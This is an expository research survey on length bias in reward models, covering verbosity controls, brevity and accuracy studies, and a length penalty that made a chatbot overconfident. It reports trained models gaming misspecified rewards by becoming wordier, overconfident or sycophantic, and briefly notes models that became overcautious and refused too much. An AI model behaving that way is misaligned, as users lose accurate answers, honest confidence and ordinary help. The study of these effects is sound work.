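A control like this can hide the error, since a user who leaves verbosity at zero seems to have no preference about length, but the reward still favors longer answers. Plotting helpfulness against verbosity, as the DPA paper does, would not expose the problem, because the paper's helpfulness score includes the bonus and training at v₂ = 0 maximizes that score. Moving toward the neutral setting would therefore look like a loss of helpfulness even as the answers improved. In the example, switching from A to B lowers the helpfulness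 score by 0.10 and raises quality by 0.04.

### Using the control to measure the error

A researcher could also use this control to estimate a. At the neutral weight, training rewards only quality, so if training works well, the answers should be best there. The researcher could generate answers to the same prompts at a series of weights and have people rate the answers' quality. If the ratings peaked at (0.98, −0.20), a would be 0.20 / 0.98, or about 0.2. A peak at (1, 0) would suggest that a is close to zero.

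The ratings must come from people who do not share the reward model's bias. GPT-4's ratings would be a poor choice because they defined the helpfulness score. Human raters would need enough time to check the content. The study would also need many ratings, because quality changes little near its peak. The value of a may vary between kinds of prompt, in which case no single weight is neutral for all of them.

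We can also measure *a* without training a chatbot. For pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in length, *a* is the difference in helpfulness score divided by the difference in verbosity score. Such pairs are hard to produce, as the rewriting tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues showed.

Records of the weights users choose would not be enough to tell why they chose them. If most people settled on a verbosity weight near −0.2, they might be canceling out the reward model's bonus for length, or they might like short answers.

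Researchers have already tried correcting for a. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a reward model on 19 attributes and found that most of them correlated strongly with verbosity. They adjusted each one:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity

For each attribute, they chose the λ that brought the attribute's correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback to zero. This λ is an estimate of a, but it has the same weakness as the leaderboard adjustments. It will be too large if the better answers in UltraFeedback also tend to be longer.

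The required correction also depends on the data. The correlation between human ratings of helpfulness and verbosity was 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang, Dong and colleagues see the lower correlation as an advantage for training, since a reward model is less likely to learn to associate verbosity with helpfulness.

They also searched for the attribute weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench. The best weight for verbosity was −0.40 for their 70-billion-parameter reward model and −0.33 for their 340-billion-parameter one. These are not clean estimates of a. The search gave complexity a positive weight, and if complex answers also tend to be wordy, part of the negative weight on verbosity may just offset the reward for complexity. When the researchers trained chatbots with DPO, they scored answers on helpfulness, correctness and coherence alone, which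 set the verbosity weight back to zero.

### Later versions of the control

Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, moves the control from the prompt into the model's parameters. The method trains one parameter change for helpfulness and another for verbosity, then adds them to the original model in whatever proportions the user chooses:

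new parameters = original parameters + λ₁ × helpfulness change + λ₂ × verbosity change

It trains on a linear approximation of the model to keep the results of mixing predictable. In tests on a one-billion-parameter model, the trade-off changed smoothly as λ₂ rose. When the changes came from ordinary DPO, helpfulness dropped sharply for some mixtures. The two changes were also nearly perpendicular, but this does not show that the helpfulness change leaves length alone, because perpendicular parameter changes can still affect the same feature of an answer. Part of the evaluation used DPA's reward model, so any length bonus in that model's helpfulness score would affect these results too.

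Other methods restrict the weights. In *Meta-Aligner* (2026), for example, they cannot be negative and must add up to one. If verbosity were an objective in such a system, users could not give it the negative weight needed to cancel a length bonus. The developer would have to offer conciseness as an objective instead.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) expresses the weights as percentages in plain language, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Its prompt describes helpfulness as providing "a thorough, professional, fact-rich response with details". That description comes close to including length, so a user who asks for more helpfulness will probably get longer answers.

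*One Model for All* (2026) distinguishes controllability, meaning that behavior changes systematically with what the user specifies, from alignment with one fixed preference. A verbosity setting can be fully controllable even if its zero point is in the wrong place, because answers still get shorter when the user asks for less verbosity. Showing that answers change with the setting therefore doesn't show that its default is right. The same applies to the verbosity parameters of commercial models.

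### Describing the preference to a reward model

A developer could also tell the reward model in words what a user likes and have it score answers accordingly. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works on 288 artificial user profiles. Each profile combines one of 18 sets of values, taken from answers to the World Values Survey, with one of 16 combinations of style preferences covering verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

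GPT-4o wrote answers with opposing stances to 24 questions, and the researchers had them rewritten in different styles. Verbose versions averaged 218 words and concise ones 49. In each of the resulting 165,888 pairs, one answer fitted the user's profile better. The researchers tested two trained reward models and four general chatbots acting as judges, under 11 prompting conditions.

With a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best model chose correctly just under 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly under this condition. Still, the results show that the pairs had recognizable right answers and that the models had trouble picking out the relevant preferences from a long profile.

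With no profile, most of the models favored verbose answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favored concise ones. A reward model therefore already has a style bias before it receives a user's preference, and the size and direction of that bias vary by model.

The researchers also tested whether the models favored style or values. One answer matched the user's values in a style the user disliked, and the other had the right style but fitted the values less well. When the prompt did not specify which mattered more, the models favored the style match by an average of 32.8 percentage points. The gap was largest, at 46.6 points, for one of the trained reward models. The models still favored style when the researchers cut the profile to four statements of each kind, so the long list of values was not the only cause.

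In a chatbot trained on such scores, a request for brevity could outweigh the content of the answer. The size of this risk is uncertain, since the models may have favored style partly because it was easier to detect. The verbose answers were more than four times as long as the concise ones, whereas on topics such as abortion, the answer that fitted the user's values less well was sometimes just more neutral.

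## Verbosity settings in commercial models and their effect on correctness

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it gave programmers a new parameter called verbosity, with the values low, medium (the default) and high. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the parameter is meant to help steer the default length of answers. The announcement does not mention length bias in reward models or explain how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond to the parameter, so it would be a guess to call the parameter a correction for a misspecified reward. Users cannot tell from the labels which level, if any, comes closest to the length people would want on reflection.

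### How the parameter works

Explicit instructions take priority over the verbosity parameter. A request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at every level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a guide to a later model, adds that the parameter sets a general range of tokens and that prompts can still change the length within that range.

OpenAI illustrates the verbosity levels with three answers to why the sky is blue. The low answer has about 90 words and the high one about 270, but the high answer leaves out facts that appear in the shorter ones. Only the low answer mentions that air molecules are much smaller than the wavelength of visible light, and only the medium answer includes the formula that relates scattering to wavelength. The model writes a new answer at each level, so the setting can change which facts the user sees.

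Two other parameters affect length. A token limit is a hard cap, and a model that reaches it stops, even mid-sentence. Verbosity, according to an OpenAI help page, "influences detail level but not hard limits". Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. A developer can combine high effort with low verbosity to get a short answer after long reasoning.

Shorter answers could be just as correct, since OpenAI says that GPT-5.2's approach to reasoning stays mostly the same when verbosity changes. It also says that the shorter wording "can either improve or diminish answer quality". But GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none", and for that setting OpenAI advises developers to have the model outline its steps before answering. Those steps are part of the visible answer, so low verbosity might shorten the reasoning too.

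### Length controls in later models

The right verbosity level depends on the model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suggested that developers who want concise responses will often get better results by starting with the low setting. *Using GPT-5.6* says that GPT-5.6 tends to be more concise by default and that a broad instruction such as "Be concise" can make its answers too brief. OpenAI recommends specifying what a short answer must keep, such as the supporting evidence and any important caveat, and what it can drop, such as introductions and repetition.

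GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed, formatted responses, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends changing this through the prompt. The verbosity parameter does not appear in that guide, including its list of unsupported parameters, or on the model's specification page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Anthropic's closest equivalent is a parameter called effort, with five levels from low to max. It applies to all the tokens Claude produces, including reasoning and tool calls. But according to Anthropic's *Effort*, the parameter barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies and does not reliably shorten those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tells developers to ask for a length in the prompt instead. Such prompts need adjusting between models because, according to Anthropic's migration guide, Opus 5 writes longer replies by default than Opus 4.8.

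### Short answers to misleading questions

Correcting a false premise usually takes more words than accepting it. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) tested 17 models on questions in English, French and Spanish, some based on reliable sources and others on satirical websites or misleading forum posts. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. The story is false, so a good answer has to challenge it instead of naming a country.

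Le Jeune and colleagues asked each model the questions with neutral instructions and with instructions to be brief, using several wordings of each. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse under the brief instructions, with drops of up to 20%. The researchers suggest that brevity can suppress the nuance or justification a model needs to reject false content.

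That explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect on current models is unclear. The 20% figure is the largest drop rather than the average, and the tested models date from May 2025 or earlier. One of the instructions asked for an answer "in a few words", which is far shorter than OpenAI's sample answer at low verbosity.

### Whether brevity can prevent mistakes

Longer answers also give a model more chances to go wrong. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 standard test problems. On 115 of them, small models (up to 10 billion parameters) did better than large ones (over 70 billion). Hakim then gave those problems to three small models and four large ones (two of the large ones actually had fewer than 70 billion parameters), limiting answers to 50 words in mathematics and 10 in reading comprehension. The large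 models' accuracy rose 26.3 percentage points from 40.2%, while the small models' accuracy fell 3.1 points from 84.4%.

The effect varied with the type of problem. In school mathematics and in science, the large models overtook the small ones. On a reading test that requires combining information from several sentences, the gap did not shrink. When the models could give only a final answer, accuracy fell in both groups, which suggests that some written working is useful.

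The choice of problems probably exaggerates the benefit. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems, and chance details of the prompt's wording determine which 70. If a researcher rewords the prompt and retries the 30 failures, the model will solve about 21 of them, even if the new wording is no better. Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly and small ones well, so almost any new prompt would probably have helped the large models and hurt the small ones. The small models lost very little, so this may not explain the whole improvement. A fairer test would use brief prompts on all 1,485 problems, including those the large models already solved.

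Borisov and colleagues summarize work by Chiang and Lee (2024), who used mathematics questions that already contained the answer. Models trained with RLHF still wrote out long calculations and often introduced errors. GPT-4, as the judge, tended to rate long answers higher even when they were wrong and a competing short answer was right. A reward based on such judgments would train a chatbot to give longer, less accurate answers.

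Length can also be a sign of uncertainty. Borisov and colleagues describe other research in which models' wordier answers were often less accurate, and wordiness correlated with signs that the model was unsure. Asking such a model for a shorter answer would remove this warning sign without supplying the missing knowledge.

### Shortening an answer versus cutting it off

*Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi et al., 2026) measured overall quality instead of accuracy. It used 330 questions from public chatbot tests and three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The method asks the model for a complete answer within about 200 words. If the answer still runs long, the method raises the probability of stopping, but only at a natural break such as the end of a sentence. Another language model, Phi-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

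| Method | Reduction in tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | – | 8.42 |
| 200-word instruction alone | 45.3% | 8.07 |
| Instruction and stopping rule | 47.6% | 8.04 |
| Ordinary answers cut off to save as much | 47.6% | 6.46 |

Cutting answers off did far more damage than asking for shorter ones, so a token limit is a poor substitute for a verbosity setting. Still, Phi-4 labeled 22.9% of the full method's answers as omitting something the user had asked for, compared with 12.6% of ordinary answers. The true increase is uncertain because Phi-4's labels matched a human reader's poorly and overcounted omissions. The small drop in average score is also hard to interpret, since language models used as judges often score longer answers higher.

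Another comparison covered eight subjects, but with only one question per subject and one model. The programming answer became 62% shorter and the creative writing answer 23% shorter, while the mathematics answer grew from 183 to 260 tokens because the 200-word target was longer than the answer needed to be. All eight of the method's answers ended properly, but the comparison did not measure their correctness.

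In one example, the model's shorter answer about type 2 diabetes included the claim that genetics plays a role in about 30% of cases and lifestyle accounts for the remaining 70%. The longer answer did not include this claim, which is misleading because genes and lifestyle usually contribute to the same case.

### Why short answers can look more faithful

Some chatbots retrieve documents and base their answers on them. Researchers often measure the faithfulness of these answers, meaning the share of claims that the documents support:

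faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) used a language model to split each answer into claims and check each claim against the retrieved documents. Answers contained fewer claims when the prompts asked for one-sentence answers.

The formula can favor short answers because unsupported claims lower the score but omissions don't. Suppose a short answer makes two claims and the documents support both, for a score of 1. A long answer makes twelve claims, of which the documents support nine, so it scores only 0.75 despite having seven more supported claims than the short answer.

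Some of the claims counted as unsupported may not be mistakes. In a small test, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied the same measure to 20 answers. The measure counted advice, arithmetic on figures in the documents and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. All 20 answers lost points, including five in which the author had found no unsupported claims. Longer answers have more room for such sentences.

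A higher faithfulness score for concise answers is weak evidence that they are more accurate. Researchers would learn more by counting supported and unsupported claims separately, because the counts would also show how much a short answer leaves out.

Adjusting the scores for length would remove much of the effect that a user would get from a concise prompt, because the prompt is supposed to reduce length. The adjusted scores would estimate how faithful the concise answers would be if they were as long as the others, but users who ask for short answers won't see those longer versions.

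### What a user can infer, and what a developer could publish

Someone who sets verbosity to low can expect a shorter, less detailed answer, but it may not contain the same facts as a longer one or be equally accurate. A longer answer seems safer when the question might rest on a false premise. For a self-contained calculation, a short answer with some working may be as good or better. None of these experiments tested OpenAI's parameter itself, so the effect of each level on correctness remains unknown.

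OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* lists overly verbose answers among the recurring problems the company saw while working with startups. It says that no single configuration is best and advises developers to run their own tests. This advice is sensible for a business that has a set of typical questions with known answers, but most individual users don't have one.

To inform those users, a developer would have to run the same questions at every verbosity level, keep reasoning effort fixed, and publish:

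- the typical length of the answers and how much it varies
- the share of correct answers to questions with a definite answer
- how often the model corrects a false premise
- how many of the necessary facts and caveats, listed in advance, the answers include
- the number of false claims per answer, as well as their share of all claims.

The developer should report these results separately for different kinds of question, since an average could hide a loss on misleading questions behind a gain in mathematics. New models would need new tests because their default lengths change. Each test would need about 1,800 questions per verbosity level to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, or fewer if every level received the same questions.

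OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement reports test results at different levels of reasoning effort, but none at different levels of verbosity. Outside researchers could produce much of the missing data, because the verbosity parameter lets them change the level while keeping the prompt the same.

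## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues found that a chatbot they had trained with a length penalty learned to write shorter answers but also to sound more certain, and it gave more wrong answers. They call the general problem reward bias substitution, in which a developer removes one artifact from the reward and training then pushes the model toward another. A length setting could also make a model sound more certain if its developer trained it in a similar way.

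### The experiment

The researchers started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chatbot from Meta, and trained it on prompts from UltraFeedback. A Skywork reward model scored each answer, and the penalty subtracted λ points per hundred tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt (four here) and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. They did four runs for each value of λ.

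To measure confidence, the researchers asked the trained models 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The models had to give their best guess and the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the guesses against the correct answers. The researchers also checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. To measure sycophancy, they pushed back on the models' answers and counted how often a model gave up a correct one.

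| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers given up | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

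Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the stated confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

At λ = 8, the changes in length, confidence, accuracy, separation and calibration error were statistically significant, but the changes in MMLU accuracy and sycophancy were not. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF in general. A developer who tested only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked without doing harm.

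The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell. The drop in accuracy accounted for 0.15 of the increase, and higher stated confidence accounted for the other 0.04. If the model had been well calibrated, its confidence would have fallen along with its accuracy.

The side effects also seem to depend on the strength of the penalty. At λ = 4, the penalty roughly canceled the growth in answer length that RLHF had caused, and the side effects were small and mostly within the range of chance. At λ = 8, answers were shorter than the original chatbot's, and the side effects were clear. Four runs per value are too few to show that the milder penalty is safe or to estimate the larger effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

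### Why confidence may have increased

Reward models tend to favor confident wording. Fein and colleagues found a bias toward overconfidence in strong recent reward models, and Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues in which reward models scored an answer higher when it ended with a higher stated confidence. A length penalty adds to the incentive to sound confident. At λ = 8, a 25-token caveat lowers the score by two points, on top of anything the reward model deducts for sounding unsure, so leaving out the caveat is an easy way to raise the score.

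This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. They suggest checking whether the reward model's scores rise with stated confidence among answers of equal length. The explanation fits the confidence better than the lost accuracy, because the TriviaQA test asks only for a guess and a probability, which leaves little text to cut. An increase in refusals would also lower accuracy. The researchers think this is unlikely, but they did not count refusals.

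They also acknowledge that the experiment used only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts, and that the accuracy, separation and calibration results all depend on the same AI judge.

Other studies suggest that the same training pressure could produce faults other than overconfidence. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the same Skywork reward model and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong AI judge rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. Miao and colleagues trained three other chatbots with a similar length penalty and found that they became overcautious and refused too much, although they showed this only through examples.

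### How a correction removes one feature

In the experiment, the researchers chose λ themselves. Many published corrections estimate the right amount from data instead. The developer takes a fixed set of answers, called the audit set here, and fits a regression that predicts the reward model's scores from features of the answers:

score ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + …

The correction, known as a projection, then subtracts the length part:

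corrected score = score − g₁ × length

If the developer repeats the regression on the same answers, the weight on length will be exactly zero and the other weights will be unchanged, so the correction is certain to pass this test. But the trained chatbot writes new answers, and its behavior depends on how length, confidence and accuracy are correlated in the answers it tends to write.

The following example uses a model from the paper with invented numbers. Measure each feature in standard deviations from the starting chatbot's average, and suppose that

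score = length + confidence + accuracy

Users care only about accuracy. The starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and more accurate (0.3), while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. If the features are normally distributed and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1, training shifts each feature by its own weight plus, for every other feature, that other feature's weight times the correlation between the two.

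| Reward used in training | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| Length removed | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The correction shortens answers, as intended, but the shift in confidence doubles even though the reward's weight on confidence is unchanged. The original reward favored long answers, which hedged more, and this partly offset the reward for confidence. Accuracy falls because the longer answers were also more accurate.

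### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether the true reward (what people want, here accuracy) rises or falls in the trained model's answers and whether another artifact changes in them. Varying only the starting chatbot's correlations can produce all five outcomes in the example.

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
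|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Bias substitution | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Length falls by one standard deviation in every row, so readers can't tell from length which outcome has occurred. Substitution also includes what the researchers call neutral cases, where another artifact changes and accuracy stays the same.

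They classify the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward. If they had used MMLU accuracy instead, the same result would have counted as neutral, so the reliability of the classification depends on how well the chosen measure reflects what people want.

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the correction removed useful information that length carried. To find out which, the developer can try several fractions of the correction, which is easy with a numerical length setting. If any fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction removed useful information.

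The outcome can also depend on the audit set. In one simulation, the reward followed a curve as length increased. A correction estimated from answers of typical length lowered the true reward. Estimating it from unusually short answers gave a slope of −1.4 instead of 1.0, and the true reward rose. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that a correction fitted to human judgments will work like one fitted to an AI judge's.

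### What tests on a fixed set of answers can miss

Most reward-model benchmarks test only a fixed set of answers. The paper's first theorem shows that no such test can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer.

The proof works much like the table above. It pairs the same audit set, reward and correction with four different starting chatbots, whose correlations match the pattern in the first four rows. Any test on the audit set therefore gives the same result all four times, but the four trained chatbots end up with four different outcomes.

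One objection is that a developer usually knows which chatbot they are going to train. If the audit answers come from that chatbot and β is known, the developer can weight each answer by e^(score / β) to estimate how the trained version will behave. The researchers accept this, but point out that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers the starting chatbot rarely writes, since the sample will contain few of them. The theorem therefore applies most directly to public benchmarks, whose answers come from other models.

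Fixed tests can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying quality. RewardBench accuracy correlated at 0.75 with how well the reward models picked the best of several answers, and at 0.61 with how well chatbots did after full training. A developer could reasonably use such a score to rule out poor reward models, but a good score would not show that a correction had worked.

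Tests based on rankings also can't detect a change in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as doubling β, so the chatbot changes less. A correction can alter the spread of the scores by accident, so the researchers advise reporting the scores' standard deviation before and after the correction.

The second theorem gives a sufficient test for identifying the outcome, which is to train one chatbot on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compare their own answers on the true reward and on every other artifact of interest. The proof is short because the five outcomes are defined only by the average changes in these quantities, which the test measures.

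The practical difficulty is deciding which features count as artifacts and finding a trustworthy measure of the true reward. A test that finds no substitution rules it out only among the features on the list. Averages can also hide changes, for example if a chatbot becomes more confident on half the questions and less confident on the other half.

### Testing published corrections

The researchers tested two existing length corrections on five reward models. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and selected the one each reward model scored highest, before and after correction.

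A correction by Huang and colleagues fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model chooses only among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the reward models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

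In comparisons that adjusted for length, the corrected choices were slightly better for two reward models, slightly worse for two and about the same for the fifth. On school mathematics problems, the share of one reward model's choices that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The correction by Fein and colleagues removes a pattern in the reward model's internal activity that distinguishes long answers from short ones. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the length correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the choices of four. The fifth model's corrected choices won only 46.2% of comparisons. The comparison between the two methods deserves some caution because three researchers, including Fein and Lamparth, worked on both papers, and they tested Huang and colleagues' correction at its standard strength without tuning it.

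Neither re-test measured other artifacts. The poorer choices could therefore reflect overcorrection or substitution.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these five came only from the re-tests. Another twelve reported better answers after training but tracked too few other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a trained model's answers. None of the 30 measured the trained model's confidence. Many of these corrections may work well, but a developer choosing between them can't tell which ones have side effects.

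### Other ways to penalize length

Researchers disagree about whether length penalties must reduce accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their training often rewards answers that a program can check, so it gives less reward for sounding confident.

*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that stronger penalties shortened answers faster but reduced accuracy more for the same amount of shortening. Early in training, shorter answers were more likely to be correct, but this advantage shrank as training continued. The penalty seems to remove redundant steps at first and useful ones later.

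*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes such losses to poor optimization. Its method simply cuts off answers at a length limit, but changes other parts of the training. Answers became more than 70% shorter, and accuracy was higher than with any earlier method in the comparison. This is good evidence that a model can give much shorter answers without getting worse at problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about ordinary chat, where a learned reward model may also favor a confident tone.

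A penalty can also protect accuracy directly. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a design by Arora and Zanette in which a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns

1 − α × f(length)

Here f runs from 0 to 1 and compares the answer's length with the lengths of other correct answers to the same question. With α at 0.5, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.63. A wrong answer can never score higher than a correct one by being short. At λ = 8, the penalty that made Llama overconfident gives an answer eight more points for being 100 tokens shorter, whether or not it is right.

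*Magistral* (2025) describes a narrower penalty that Mistral, a French AI company, used for its reasoning model. The penalty signals to the model that its answer is nearing the maximum length, so it puts little pressure on short answers.

### Length and taking the user's side

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. An AI judge labeled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behavior.

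Answers that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), possibly because disagreeing, like correcting a false premise, takes more words. The models also gave a simple verdict in a separate query. Whether that verdict favored the poster was not reliably linked to the length of the longer answer.

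This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that asking for a shorter answer makes a model more likely to take the user's side. In the training experiment, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often models gave up correct answers. But that test measured whether a model keeps a correct answer under pressure, which may be quite different from whether it criticizes someone's behavior.

### Testing a length setting

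Whether these results apply to a length setting depends on how the developer built it. The closest case is a setting trained with a reward that subtracts points for length, as in Directional Preference Alignment. If that method's helpfulness score favors a confident tone, the model could become overconfident at the concise end of the control. The model uses the same parameters at every setting of the control, so the effect might spread to the default.

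A prompt instruction such as "answer briefly" cannot cause this kind of learning. It may still lead the model to drop caveats, but that is a separate effect and needs its own test. The training behind GPT-5's verbosity parameter is unclear, so the Llama experiment is a reason to test the parameter for the same problem but is not evidence that the problem exists there.

A test would record four things together at every position of the setting:

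- the length of the answers
- stated confidence, and how often ordinary answers express doubt
- accuracy on free-form questions as well as multiple-choice ones
- sycophancy, both when a user disputes a correct answer and when a user asks for a judgment of their own behavior.

How accuracy and confidence change together matters more than any single result. If both fall at the "low" position, users get some warning that the short answers are less reliable, but they get none if confidence rises while accuracy falls, as happened with Llama. The grader should be independent of the reward model used in training.

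Outside researchers can run this test on a finished product, but can only compare its positions with one another. If training made the model overconfident at every position, the test could show no difference between them. The developer could find this problem by training a second version without the length term and comparing the two. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such comparisons with at least two unrelated starting models, because the same correction can help one and harm another.

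## Hedging as a setting

In the paired tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models usually scored the vaguer of two answers higher. But several other studies, which Lamparth and colleagues collect in an appendix, found that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. These findings can both be true because a vague answer, which claims little, can still sound sure.

One of the vague answers in the paired tests expresses no doubt at all: "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." Disclaimers differ from calibrated uncertainty, which varies with the chance that the answer is right, because a chatbot can attach the same warning to every answer, right or wrong.

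Suppose someone asks when a local bridge opened, and the chatbot's best guess, 1931, has a 70% chance of being right.

| Wording | Example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The bridge opened in 1931. | A date, with no sign of doubt |
| Vague | The bridge opened in the first half of the twentieth century. | Something very likely true but not much use |
| Disclaimer | The bridge opened in 1931. I am an AI and can make mistakes. | A date, with the same warning as every other answer |
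| Calibrated | The bridge probably opened in 1931. I am about 70% sure. | A date, and how far to trust it |

The two biases may reinforce each other. If raters mark down both errors and expressions of doubt, a vague answer in a confident tone avoids both penalties. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested it.

### How reward models score doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones (such as "I'm 100% certain it's") scored 0.82, and hedged ones (such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's") scored −1.86.

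They then examined the human comparisons used to train the reward model. Raters chose hedged answers about 9% less often than plain ones. They also slightly preferred plain answers to emphatic ones, so they did not simply favor certainty. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 9% difference corresponds to a score gap of less than half a point, but the reward model's gap between plain and hedged openings was almost six points. The comparison is rough because the test openings stopped before giving an answer, but it suggests that training greatly enlarged a small human bias.

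Raters may also favor confident answers because they miss the mistakes in them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers look for errors in answers written in different tones, then compared the results with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors when the answers were assertive. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn to overrate assertive answers.

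*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect when a confidence score was added to the end of an answer. Given two copies of the same answer, one with a high score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3), the reward models favored the high-confidence copy, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Retraining a reward model to favor high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones reduced the calibration error of a chatbot trained with it by 6.44 percentage points on school mathematics problems, compared with ordinary training. However, this method treats the preferred answer as the correct one, so a chatbot could learn to be confident about popular answers instead of true ones.

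Those results are now history, but newer reward models have the same bias. Fein and colleagues tested five, including the OpenAssistant model, on knowledge and reasoning questions. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of the answers. A good reward model would rank the answers in this order:

1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct.

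All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

The researchers then corrected the models for hedging as they had for length, by removing the matching pattern from the models' internal activity. Afterward, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions they judged correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

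The same approach was less reliable for confidence labels (low, medium or high). In one reward model, it raised the correlation between the favored label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, though removing only half of the pattern left the correlation unchanged. Some of the reward models' response to stated confidence is therefore useful, and too strong a correction removes it.

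### Why the right confidence is not a matter of taste

People can reasonably want answers of different lengths. Stated confidence is different because it is a claim about how likely the answer is to be right. That claim can be false, and a user's preference for less hedging does not make the answer more likely to be right.

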